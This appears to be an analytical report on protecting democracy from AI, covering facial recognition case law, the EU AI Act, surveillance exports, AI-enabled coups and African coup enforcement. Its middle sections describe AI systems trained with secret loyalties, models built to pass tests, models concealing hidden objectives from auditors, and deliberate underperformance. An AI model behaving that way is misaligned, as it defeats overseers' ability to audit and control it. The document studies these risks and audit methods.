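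*Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, urges governments to ratify the convention quickly and asks them to consider regulating AI intended for national security and defence. The Assembly can only recommend these steps. The report also warns that control over data, energy and computing could concentrate power in a few private hands.

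### Glukhin v. Russia

While governments decide whether to ratify the AI convention, the court has already ruled on facial recognition under the older one. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner that said so. The police found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin within two days, although the pictures did not name him. They arrested him at an underground station on 30 August and, by his account, told him that facial recognition cameras had found him.

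Russian law allowed people to protest alone without notifying the authorities unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, or about €283.

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and respect for private life. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call it the court's first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. On freedom of expression, the judges noted that Glukhin had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or hurt anyone. The Russian courts had considered only whether he had broken a rule.

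On privacy, the judges had strong doubts about the Russian law itself. It allowed the authorities to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court case, however trivial. The government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising the use of facial recognition. The judges also held that live facial recognition, which searches for a person as cameras film the crowd, needs the highest level of justification, and a minor offence by a peaceful protester fell far short of that.

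The court accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification, and it did not hold that facial recognition is always wrong. A government with a narrower law and proper supervision might therefore lawfully use the same cameras to look for a murderer.

### After Russia left

The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for legal costs, but he had little prospect of collecting the money. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The court could still hear the case because the events took place before then, but the Russian government had stopped answering the court's letters. A Russian law of June 2022 also bars the authorities from carrying out the court's judgments if they became final after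 15 March 2022, and Glukhin's became final in October 2023.

Expelling Russia over its war may well have been right, but it left Russians worse protected against their own police. Someone the Moscow cameras caught a week after Russia ceased to be a party could not take the same complaint to Strasbourg. Moscow had equipped all its cameras with live facial recognition by 2020, and in 2022 it had more than 220,000 cameras. Russians can still complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but it cannot force Russia to do anything.

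Membership had not restrained Russia much either. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the same court found that Russia's system for intercepting telephone calls violated the right to privacy, but Russia left the system largely unchanged.

Other organisations do no better against the most repressive states. China has never been subject to the Strasbourg court. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, where the authorities use AI to monitor the Uyghur minority. International courts mostly judge states that have accepted their jurisdiction, which a government planning to monitor all its citizens has good reason to refuse.

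One reply is that a judgment can also help people outside the country that lost. Judges in the remaining member states are expected to follow the court's interpretation of the convention, and campaigners can cite it. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *In the case of GLUKHIN v. russia (no. 11519/20), the ECtHR assessed* (2023) publicised the standard for live facial recognition within three months of the judgment. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that had intervened in the case, used the result in *European Court of Human Rights* to support its campaign for a moratorium on biometric technologies.

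This fits Simmons's view that human rights treaties work mainly through people who use them against their own government. It is thin evidence, though, because a campaign that publicises a standard may fail to get it applied. The reply is also weakest where people most need protection. In Russia, for example, a lawyer can still cite *Glukhin*, but judges have no duty to consider it.

### The EU's bans

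The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, although Mei and Sag describe EU law as mainly a way of managing risk. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse lists bans on social scoring, systems that exploit psychological vulnerabilities, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and most live biometric surveillance in public places. The bans have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine for breaking one is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies, including police forces.

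Despite the ban, police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The Act's general exemption for national security and military systems also applies.

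The Act would have prohibited the live search for Glukhin in the underground, because holding an unannounced protest is not one of the serious crimes for which it allows such searches. It would have regulated, but not banned, the police's use of facial recognition software on the Telegram pictures, because it treats searches of recorded images as high-risk. The Strasbourg court went further and found that both uses violated his rights.

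This difference could matter inside the EU. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed the police to identify attendees with facial recognition. Opponents said that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the police scanned faces live or compared recordings later.

Unlike the Council of Europe, the EU can make a member state pay. In October 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber that threatened the independence of its judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, although critics said that its replacement was not independent either. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes hold a government's institutions accountable when they control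 money that the government wants.

### Risse's trilemma

To explain why protection like the EU's is so rare, Risse argues that AI regulation can serve human rights only if the regulator meets three conditions. It must be able to make and enforce rules for the main developers and users of AI, have a large share of advanced AI development within its jurisdiction, and have a commitment to human rights that limits both the state and the market. In his view, each of the three major powers meets at most two of these conditions.

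| | Able to enforce rules | Technological power | Commitment to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Weak | Yes | Seriously deficient |
| European Union | Partly, through access to its market | No | The strongest of the three |

China has detailed data protection laws, but Risse argues that they give way whenever the Communist Party's control is at stake. In Xinjiang, the authorities have combined facial recognition, DNA and voice records, and compulsory phone software to decide whom to detain. A capable regulator without a commitment to rights can therefore make repression more efficient. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The EU has the most developed protections but builds few of the leading AI systems.

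Risse calls this a trilemma, but he accepts that one government could in principle meet all three conditions. The word describes the choice facing smaller countries, which have to deal with three blocs that each fail to meet at least one of them.

The argument seems more convincing for the most advanced AI models than for surveillance. A state needs judges and a budget for inspectors to stop its own police from scanning crowds, and it matters little who made the software. The EU's lack of large AI companies is therefore a poor excuse for weak oversight of European police. Technological power matters more for influencing surveillance abroad, because a government whose country makes the equipment can refuse to supply it. China has not ratified the ICCPR, so Risse also overstates when he writes that all three powers have ratified the relevant human rights law.

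### When repression stays at home

An instrumental argument for international enforcement is harder to make when a government spies only on its own people, because other states would gain little from the effort of stopping it. But surveillance technology can be exported. A company that perfects a system for tracking dissidents in one country can sell it to the police in another, so domestic repression can also harm people abroad.

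The trade in AI surveillance technology is large, though Risse somewhat overstates China's part in it. He cites a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as finding Chinese technology of this kind in at least 75 countries. That study, Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, counted 75 countries using AI surveillance from any supplier. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Many of the buyers were democracies, and camera networks can help catch burglars as well as dissidents.

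Risse proposes an international ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance. This would be easier to justify than most sanctions, because it withholds the means of repression without making the population poorer. It would also require suppliers only to stop contributing to a wrong, which even a strong believer in self-determination could accept. States have already taken steps in this direction. In October 2019, the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies over their role in Xinjiang. The EU requires a licence for some surveillance exports, but the AI Act does not stop European companies from selling systems abroad that they are banned from selling at home.

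The ban would prevent little harm unless most suppliers joined, because a dictator refused by one could buy from another, perhaps at a slightly higher price. China would be the hardest to persuade because it is both a leading exporter and a heavy user. A ban would also do nothing about a state that builds its own system. An instrumentalist could still object that such a state is removing opponents who might have corrected a disastrous policy, including a war. That harm is plausible but hard to quantify, and people who think privacy is a right would object without an estimate of it.

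### Applying the four questions

The people wronged are mainly residents, including some whom the police never arrest. Some may stay away from a protest because they expect the cameras to recognise them, which was one of the Strasbourg court's concerns. The people whom the police use the cameras against keep their rights even if many residents are glad of the cameras.

Domestic courts sometimes provide enough protection without outside help. Ed Bridges, a local man, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, and in 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully. Glukhin also made a serious legal argument at home, that the police had used powers that Russian law reserved for criminal cases. The Moscow courts dismissed it without properly considering it, although the Strasbourg judges later agreed that those powers could not justify what the police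 had done. The case for outside intervention is much stronger where domestic courts treat serious arguments this way.

Verification is difficult because the use of cameras is harder to observe than the cameras themselves. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, and the monitoring group OVD-Info found that the police never acknowledged it in their papers on protest cases. The Strasbourg judges had to infer its use from the speed of the identification, the government's failure to deny it and the decree under which the cameras had been installed in the underground. This evidence was a fair basis for awarding one man €9,800, but similar evidence would be a weak basis for sanctions against a country. The records that Article 14 of the AI convention requires would help a great deal if states did not keep them secret on national security grounds.

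Outsiders can also collect evidence without the government's consent. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI, drawing on journalists, trade unions and local groups. It also proposes more resources for the UN's existing human rights bodies, one of which reviews every UN member in turn. These measures would reach states that no regional court can judge, but could not punish them. Witnesses would need protection, because a government that watches everyone can find out who has been talking to investigators.

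Whether enforcement does less harm than the breach depends mostly on whom the enforcement affects. Reports, court judgments and refusals to sell surveillance equipment do residents very little harm, and other states should be entitled to use all three, although a judgment requires the accused state's prior consent. Freezing the assets of officials and companies that run an abusive system also seems proportionate when the evidence is good. Broad trade sanctions or war would be disproportionate, since the people under surveillance would suffer most. Expelling a state from a human rights court should be a last resort, because its residents would lose their right to complain there and its police could continue the surveillance.

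## Safeguards against seizing power with AI

Even a government that monitors everyone needs people to make arrests. Advanced AI could remove that need, and with it one of the main obstacles to taking over a state. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by having AI systems do work that would otherwise require many human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to carry one out.

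### Why coups have needed cooperation

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Plotters often needed only a few battalions, but those battalions had to obey, and the rest of the army had to decide not to intervene. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely join a coup, partly because they expect other soldiers to refuse.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted 190 to 0 to lift the decree, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said lawmakers had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots trained to obey the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

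AI could also replace the officials who carry out a new ruler's orders and the workers who might strike against those orders. A ruler who no longer needed human supporters could discard the allies who had helped with the coup.

Automation could in principle make coups harder. AI soldiers trained to refuse unlawful orders couldn't be swayed by threats to their families or offers of promotion. However, thousands of copies of one system will tend to make the same decision. A plotter has to win over many human soldiers, any of whom may report the plot, but would only have to corrupt the AI system's instructions once. Whether an automated army is safer than a human one therefore depends on who can change those instructions.

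### Three routes to a coup

The simplest way to seize power with AI is to build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey presidential orders can sound reasonable. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. People may not notice this gap until the president gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

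Secret loyalties are harder to spot. A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, the army might buy weapons designed by one of those successors. It might test the weapons thoroughly, but they would have been designed to pass, possibly by an AI more capable than any the testers had.

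The third route is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. A company may have good reasons to withhold a dangerous model from the public, but its executives and a few officials could still use it. They could hack into military robots, or have automated factories build weapons without workers who might reveal what was happening. Even without robots, they could use the model to win elections and find legal ways around the courts.

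A mild version of this concentration already exists. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior officials, and then extended access to government partners. Forethought recommends sharing a hacking model first with people who secure critical systems. But it also wants legislators and outside auditors to have access to powerful models, and the users the court names, the National Security Agency and NASA, are both in the executive branch.

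The routes can reinforce one another, since an executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty. All three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared, and the first two also require armies or ministries to use it widely. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so any estimate of its probability is largely a guess.

### The recommended safeguards

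For developers, the main recommendations in Forethought are to:

- write and publish rules for how their AI systems should behave, including that they must follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty;
- have several independent groups test whether the systems follow these rules;
- let auditors look for secret loyalties, with access to the model, its training data and the code used to train it;
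- protect models against tampering by their own senior executives, for instance by dividing the work among teams and having several people review all the code;
- tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share access to powerful models.

Governments should:

- require developers to do these things, through laws or as a condition of government contracts;
- give the legislature as well as the executive enough technical expertise to oversee AI companies;
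- forbid the use of government AI for a party's benefit;
- buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup;
- avoid merging all advanced AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

The three authors accept that a leader who wants to seize power could simply remove these safeguards, but they expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they found an easy opening. Removing a safeguard also takes time and attracts attention. This reasoning is plausible for someone drifting towards dictatorship, but less so for a leader who already intends to become a dictator and has a loyal majority in parliament.

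### What a foreign inspector could verify

An inspector would have to check that the government's version of an AI model follows the published rules for its behaviour. That version may differ from the commercial one. The US government, for example, used a special version of Anthropic's Claude with fewer restrictions. An inspector could test a copy of the government's model and compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's contents, with that of the model in service. A match would show that nobody had swapped the model. However, the inspector would need access to the military's computers to fingerprint the model in service, and the instructions given to a model can change its behaviour without changing its fingerprint.

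Access shared among branches of government is relatively easy to check. An inspector could ask opposition legislators and judges to show that they can use the same model as the president's staff, and they would have every reason to complain if they couldn't. They may not know about a better model that the executive has hidden, though records of computing use might reveal it. If the president has already filled the legislature with loyalists, legislators' assurances are weak evidence that access is shared.

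Inspectors could usually find out how many companies supply an army with AI, since large contracts leave public evidence and losing bidders talk about them. But the number can be misleading, because two weapons makers may have used the same company's AI to design their products, and a secret loyalty in that AI could end up in both makers' products. Inspectors would therefore have to find out who developed the AI used to design each system, and suppliers may treat that information as a trade secret.

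Limits on military AI are the hardest to verify. Satellite images may show how many large drones a state has, but not whose orders the drones follow. A state could run an exercise for inspectors in which its robots refuse an order to surround parliament, then change the software after the inspection. Inspectors could somewhat more easily check a physical off-switch, or a rule that two officers in different places must approve an order. Forethought also suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Compliance with that rule would be hard to check in advance, and although a breach might be obvious afterwards, it would probably be too late by then.

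### Finding hidden objectives

Whether an audit can find a secret loyalty depends on how much access the auditors have, and results so far are mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its training data, failed.

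Automated auditors have done worse. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the cause of that model's odd behaviour in 13 per cent of its attempts, although combining the findings of many investigations raised the figure to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tests auditors on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some had secret geopolitical loyalties, and the models did not admit to their behaviours when asked. Automated auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, and more thorough training against confessing made the task harder.

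A related danger is that a model hides how capable it is. In December 2025, researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which one team made some of five models underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell which ones.

These experiments were probably easier than a real audit in some ways, because the auditors knew there might be something to find and their opponents had no more powerful AI than they did. An executive with a large lead in AI could hide a loyalty much better. On the other hand, real auditors could spend months on a model that an army meant to rely on. For now, finding a secret loyalty would be strong evidence against a developer, but a clean audit would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. It would be reasonable to penalise a developer for refusing an audit, but unwise to let anyone command an automated army because its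 AI had passed one.

Deep access is also the kind foreign inspectors are least likely to get. Inspectors who can examine a model's weights and training data may be able to steal them, and if they learn how to make a military AI disobey, they have found a way to attack it. Proposals for a US–China agreement have included openness about AI research, which could help outside auditors keep up with developers, but auditors would still have to examine the model itself.

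### Anthropic and the Department of War

Forethought wants to write rules against misuse into contracts between companies and governments, among other places, arguing that a government cannot change such terms by itself. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War tested that idea within a year, although the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and nobody was accused of planning a coup.

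In autumn 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable, but also because such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of professional troops.

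Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

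The Department's justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations. In a later declaration, Michael explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Department called to ask. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that the company had ever wanted a part in operational decisions.

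On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

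On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a broader 2018 law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges divided two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, even with good intentions. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using an old version for ever. It also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

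On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive before.

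Without waiting for the courts to finish, the military had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It planned to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not reverse this. When Lin (2026) first suspended the measures in March, her order left the Department free to choose other suppliers.

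### Whether a company's refusal is a safeguard

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The accusation was exaggerated, but it contains a serious point. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is usually refusing an unlawful order, whereas Anthropic refused to allow some uses that it said might be legal. One might argue that in a democracy, elected legislators should decide whether surveillance law needs to change.

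The best reply is that declining to take part in something is different from controlling it. Anthropic declined to provide its own product for watching Americans or building autonomous weapons, but it did not prevent the government from doing either. It said openly that it was declining and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

This reply is convincing as long as the government can switch to another supplier. If one company's AI ran most of an army, the company could cause the country to lose a war by refusing to cooperate, or make a coup possible by agreeing. Its executives could also set self-serving limits, such as forbidding the tax authority to use the AI to investigate the company's shareholders. Greater dependence on one supplier makes its refusal a more effective safeguard, but also makes the supplier's own power harder to check.

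When a government has several suppliers, one company's refusal is less dangerous but also less effective. Anthropic's refusal caused the government some months of work and led two courts to examine what the government had done. The public also learned from it what the government wanted to be allowed to do, which has some value because people cannot object to a plan they have not heard of. But the limits stopped applying wherever the Department changed suppliers, and the government showed other companies that refusing could be expensive.

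The limits were also weak while they lasted, because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Department was using Claude. If Anthropic could not tell whether the Department was breaking the rules, a foreign inspector would have had little chance. Refusals trained into the model would be harder to ignore, but the company would then decide what the government's AI will not do. It would be better for a legislature to set those limits, courts to apply them and every supplier to build them into its models. Until a legislature does so, a company's refusal is a useful stopgap.

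### Who is harmed, and who can protect them

The first victims of an AI-enabled coup are the people who can no longer remove their rulers. On a rights-based view, this loss justifies outside action even if the new ruler is competent and hurts nobody. The argument applies especially well to AI systems with secret loyalties, because people cannot hold a ruler to account if they do not know who it is. It is harder to apply in a country whose people could not remove their old ruler either. If a general uses AI to overthrow a dictator, the people may have lost very little, and outsiders who demanded the dictator's return would not be defending the people's rights.

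A coup in a country that leads in AI may also harm people abroad. Forethought warns that a ruler with a large enough lead could dominate the rest of the world and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. The instrumental argument is strongest here, and it applies to dictatorships as well as democracies. It still has its usual weaknesses. It gives outsiders much less reason to care about a coup in a small country that buys its AI from abroad, and it could seem to justify a war that would reduce the risk only slightly. Here, the war itself might give a president an excuse to rush robots into service.

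Domestic institutions are usually the best defence against a coup. The American courts could make the Department explain itself and could set aside part of what it did, which is more than any foreign body could have achieved. But a successful coup would disable those courts and leave no domestic defence. The time for outsiders to act is therefore while domestic institutions still work, even though intervention looks least necessary then.

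### Powerful states, gradual change and military secrets

The states where a dangerous AI-enabled coup is most likely are also the hardest to coerce. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes. Other countries have some leverage, since Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to making the most advanced chips. But Taiwan would hesitate to cut off the United States, which it relies on for its defence.

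One safeguard is to make agreements before anyone has an AI army. While leaders do not know who will be able to seize power, they have reason to want protection against their rivals, including rivals at home. Forethought suggests sharing some decisions with allies, and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. The precedent is mixed, because the United States accepted a close ally's veto over its most important weapon, but Britain gave up that veto in 1948, when it needed American help and had little to bargain with.

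Gradual automation of the ministries has no clear moment of breach, so regional organisations that punish coups would find it harder to recognise than soldiers in a presidential palace. Even a single step can be hard to judge. In the Anthropic dispute, two American courts with full access to the parties disagreed about whether the government had punished a critic or merely changed suppliers. Foreign diplomats would probably not have judged it better.

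A treaty could reduce this problem by attaching duties to events that are easy to recognise, so that nobody has to prove what a leader intends. For instance, a state might have to notify the other members if it began to rely on a single supplier of military AI, ended the legislature's access to a model that the executive was using, or let one person command more than an agreed number of autonomous weapons. Some of these changes would have innocent explanations, so the other members should first ask the state to explain. Failing to notify would itself be a breach, and a much clearer one than "undermining democracy". A patient leader could still avoid notifying, but only by staying just below several thresholds at once.

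Military secrecy is the hardest obstacle, because no army will let a rival study the AI that controls its weapons. States could exclude the weapons from inspection and instead examine things such as the developer's procedures, the list of suppliers and the law on who may give orders. Domestic auditors could examine the models themselves while foreign observers checked that the auditors were independent and had the access they needed. This would expose a government that had stopped auditing altogether but not one whose auditors had joined a plot to seize power, so it should supplement protections such as whistleblower laws and divided command.

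Other states should therefore be entitled to demand notification and explanations from any state that has joined such a treaty, and to limit military and AI cooperation with one that refuses. If a group does seize power with AI, other states may also stop selling it chips and refuse to recognise it. Attacking a country because it might be heading for an AI-enabled coup would be unjustifiable on the evidence outsiders are likely to have.

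A government that buys foreign AI for its army or ministries could end up with a system secretly loyal to the foreign company or that company's government. Without needing a treaty, it can already insist on a deep audit before it buys and on keeping a second supplier. A small country may not get these terms alone, but a group of buyers might. Developers that gave them access would then find it harder to tell their own legislature that such audits were impossible.

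## How the African Union and ECOWAS enforce rules against coups

A treaty against AI-enabled coups would need its members to agree in advance on what counts as an illegal seizure of power and what they may do about one. African governments have already done this for ordinary coups through the African Union (AU) and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The AU covers the whole continent and has 55 members, while ECOWAS had 15 members until January 2025 and now has 12. In *Between Robust Norms and Centrifugal Realities*, Okafor and Nwajiaku (2025) consider Africa's rules on democracy far stronger than any other region's, but find that enforcement has often failed in recent years, especially in West Africa.

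### What counts as an unconstitutional change of government

The basic definition comes from a summit of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the AU's predecessor, in Togo in July 2000. The OAU's *Lomé Declaration* (2000) lists four situations:

- a military coup against a democratically elected government;
- intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
- its replacement by armed dissidents or rebels;
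- a government's refusal to hand over power after losing a free, fair and regular election.

The OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa* records that the same summit chose to "restrict the definition" to these four cases. The definition protects only elected governments and the winners of fair elections, so it is unclear how the rules apply when soldiers overthrow a ruler who also came to power in a coup.

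The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which its members adopted in 2007, added a fifth situation. A government also breaks the rules if it amends the constitution or other laws in a way that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". This could cover abolishing presidential term limits. Okafor and Nwajiaku count only 34 ratifications of the Charter.

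Article 1 of ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) declares zero tolerance for power "obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means", which appears to cover presidents as well as soldiers. But Article 45 allows sanctions only if democracy ends "abruptly" or there are massive human rights violations. A president who dismantles democracy slowly could therefore violate Article 1 without facing sanctions. This may have suited some of the protocol's signatories, several of whom had taken power in coups.

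### Who decides, and what they may do

At the AU, the Peace and Security Council makes the decision. It has 15 elected members and no vetoes. If diplomacy fails, Article 25 of the Charter requires the Council to suspend the state from AU activities immediately. AU heads of state may add economic measures. Coup leaders may not stand in the election that restores democracy, and other member states may not shelter them. Under the Lomé Declaration, a new regime has up to six months to restore constitutional order before it faces targeted sanctions such as visa bans and trade restrictions. Under the Declaration, these sanctions should not make ordinary citizens suffer disproportionately.

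ECOWAS's heads of state decide on sanctions. The 2001 protocol lists possible sanctions in increasing order of severity, from refusing to back the offending state's candidates for international posts to suspending it from ECOWAS decision-making, and allows the leaders to go further.

The two organisations differ most over force. The AU's founding treaty, which the OAU adopted in 2000, condemns unconstitutional changes of government but does not make a coup alone grounds for sending troops. A member can, however, ask the AU to intervene to restore peace. Under Article 25 of ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention* (1999), a council of nine members can authorise anything from mediation to military intervention after the "overthrow or attempted overthrow" of a democratically elected government. The protocol does not require the approval of whoever controls the capital.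 The UN Charter requires Security Council authorisation for enforcement by regional bodies, so lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to such an intervention years in advance by signing a treaty.

### The Gambia, 2017

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994 and had signed the 2001 protocol. On 1 December 2016, he lost an election to Adama Barrow by 39.6 per cent to 43.3 per cent. He conceded, but on 9 December he demanded a new vote. Hartmann (2017), in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia*, reports that many observers blamed this reversal on a threat to prosecute Jammeh, which one of Barrow's allies had made two days earlier.

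Four West African presidents failed to persuade Jammeh to step down on 13 December. Four days later, ECOWAS put troops on alert. The AU announced that it would no longer recognise him as president from 19 January. Barrow was sworn in that day at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The Security Council unanimously backed ECOWAS in ensuring respect for the election result "by political means first". *Security Endorses Recognition by African Union, Regional States, of Adama Barrow* (UN Security Council, 2017) records a statement by Bolivia's representative that force would need a separate resolution. Some troops crossed the border that day anyway, then stopped for one more round of talks. Jammeh left the country on 21 January, after hardly any fighting.

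Conditions for the intervention were unusually good. The Gambia's army had roughly 1,200 soldiers, and its chief had declared his allegiance to Barrow. According to Global Observatory, the intervention force eventually numbered about 7,000. Senegal surrounds The Gambia on land, and Jammeh had no powerful friends. ECOWAS had made a similar threat in Côte d'Ivoire in 2011 against a president with a stronger army and more allies, but its members could not agree to attack, and French and UN troops did most of the fighting.

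Jammeh went into exile in Equatorial Guinea, reportedly with $11.4 million and a fleet of luxury cars. The Gambia got a new government, but because he had been allowed to leave, his victims did not get justice at the time. The troops stayed for years. PRIF, a German peace research institute, found that Gambians mostly saw the intervention as protection, though some described the soldiers as an "occupying force".

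### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023, the presidential guard in Niger detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Niger, suspended trade and financial transactions, and threatened force if the soldiers did not reinstate him within a week. Nigeria stopped supplying Niger with electricity. On 10 August, ECOWAS ordered a standby force to deploy. Africanews' *Nigeriens are adapting to escalating living expenses* (2023) reports that Nigeria, Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire said they would contribute troops. The AU suspended Niger later that month.

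ECOWAS never sent the force into Niger. Bazoum had not resigned, so ECOWAS had a recognised president to defend, as it did in The Gambia. But Niger's army had sided with the coup, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them. Nigeria's senators also urged their president to find a political solution.

That left the sanctions, which hurt people who had not taken part in the coup. PBS's *Many in Niger are suffering under coup-related sanctions* reports that Niger lost more than 70 per cent of its electricity supply, and that the sanctions had little or no effect on the junta's ambitions. The African Mirror's *Ecowas breakup could push up food prices and worsen hunger* describes food as exempt from the sanctions, but the exemption did little good while the border was closed. eNCA's *Sanctions deepen economic misery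 in post-coup Niger* reports that 7,300 tons of food aid were stuck in transit. The medical charity MSF was alarmed because it and other organisations already treated about 400,000 severely malnourished children in Niger every year.

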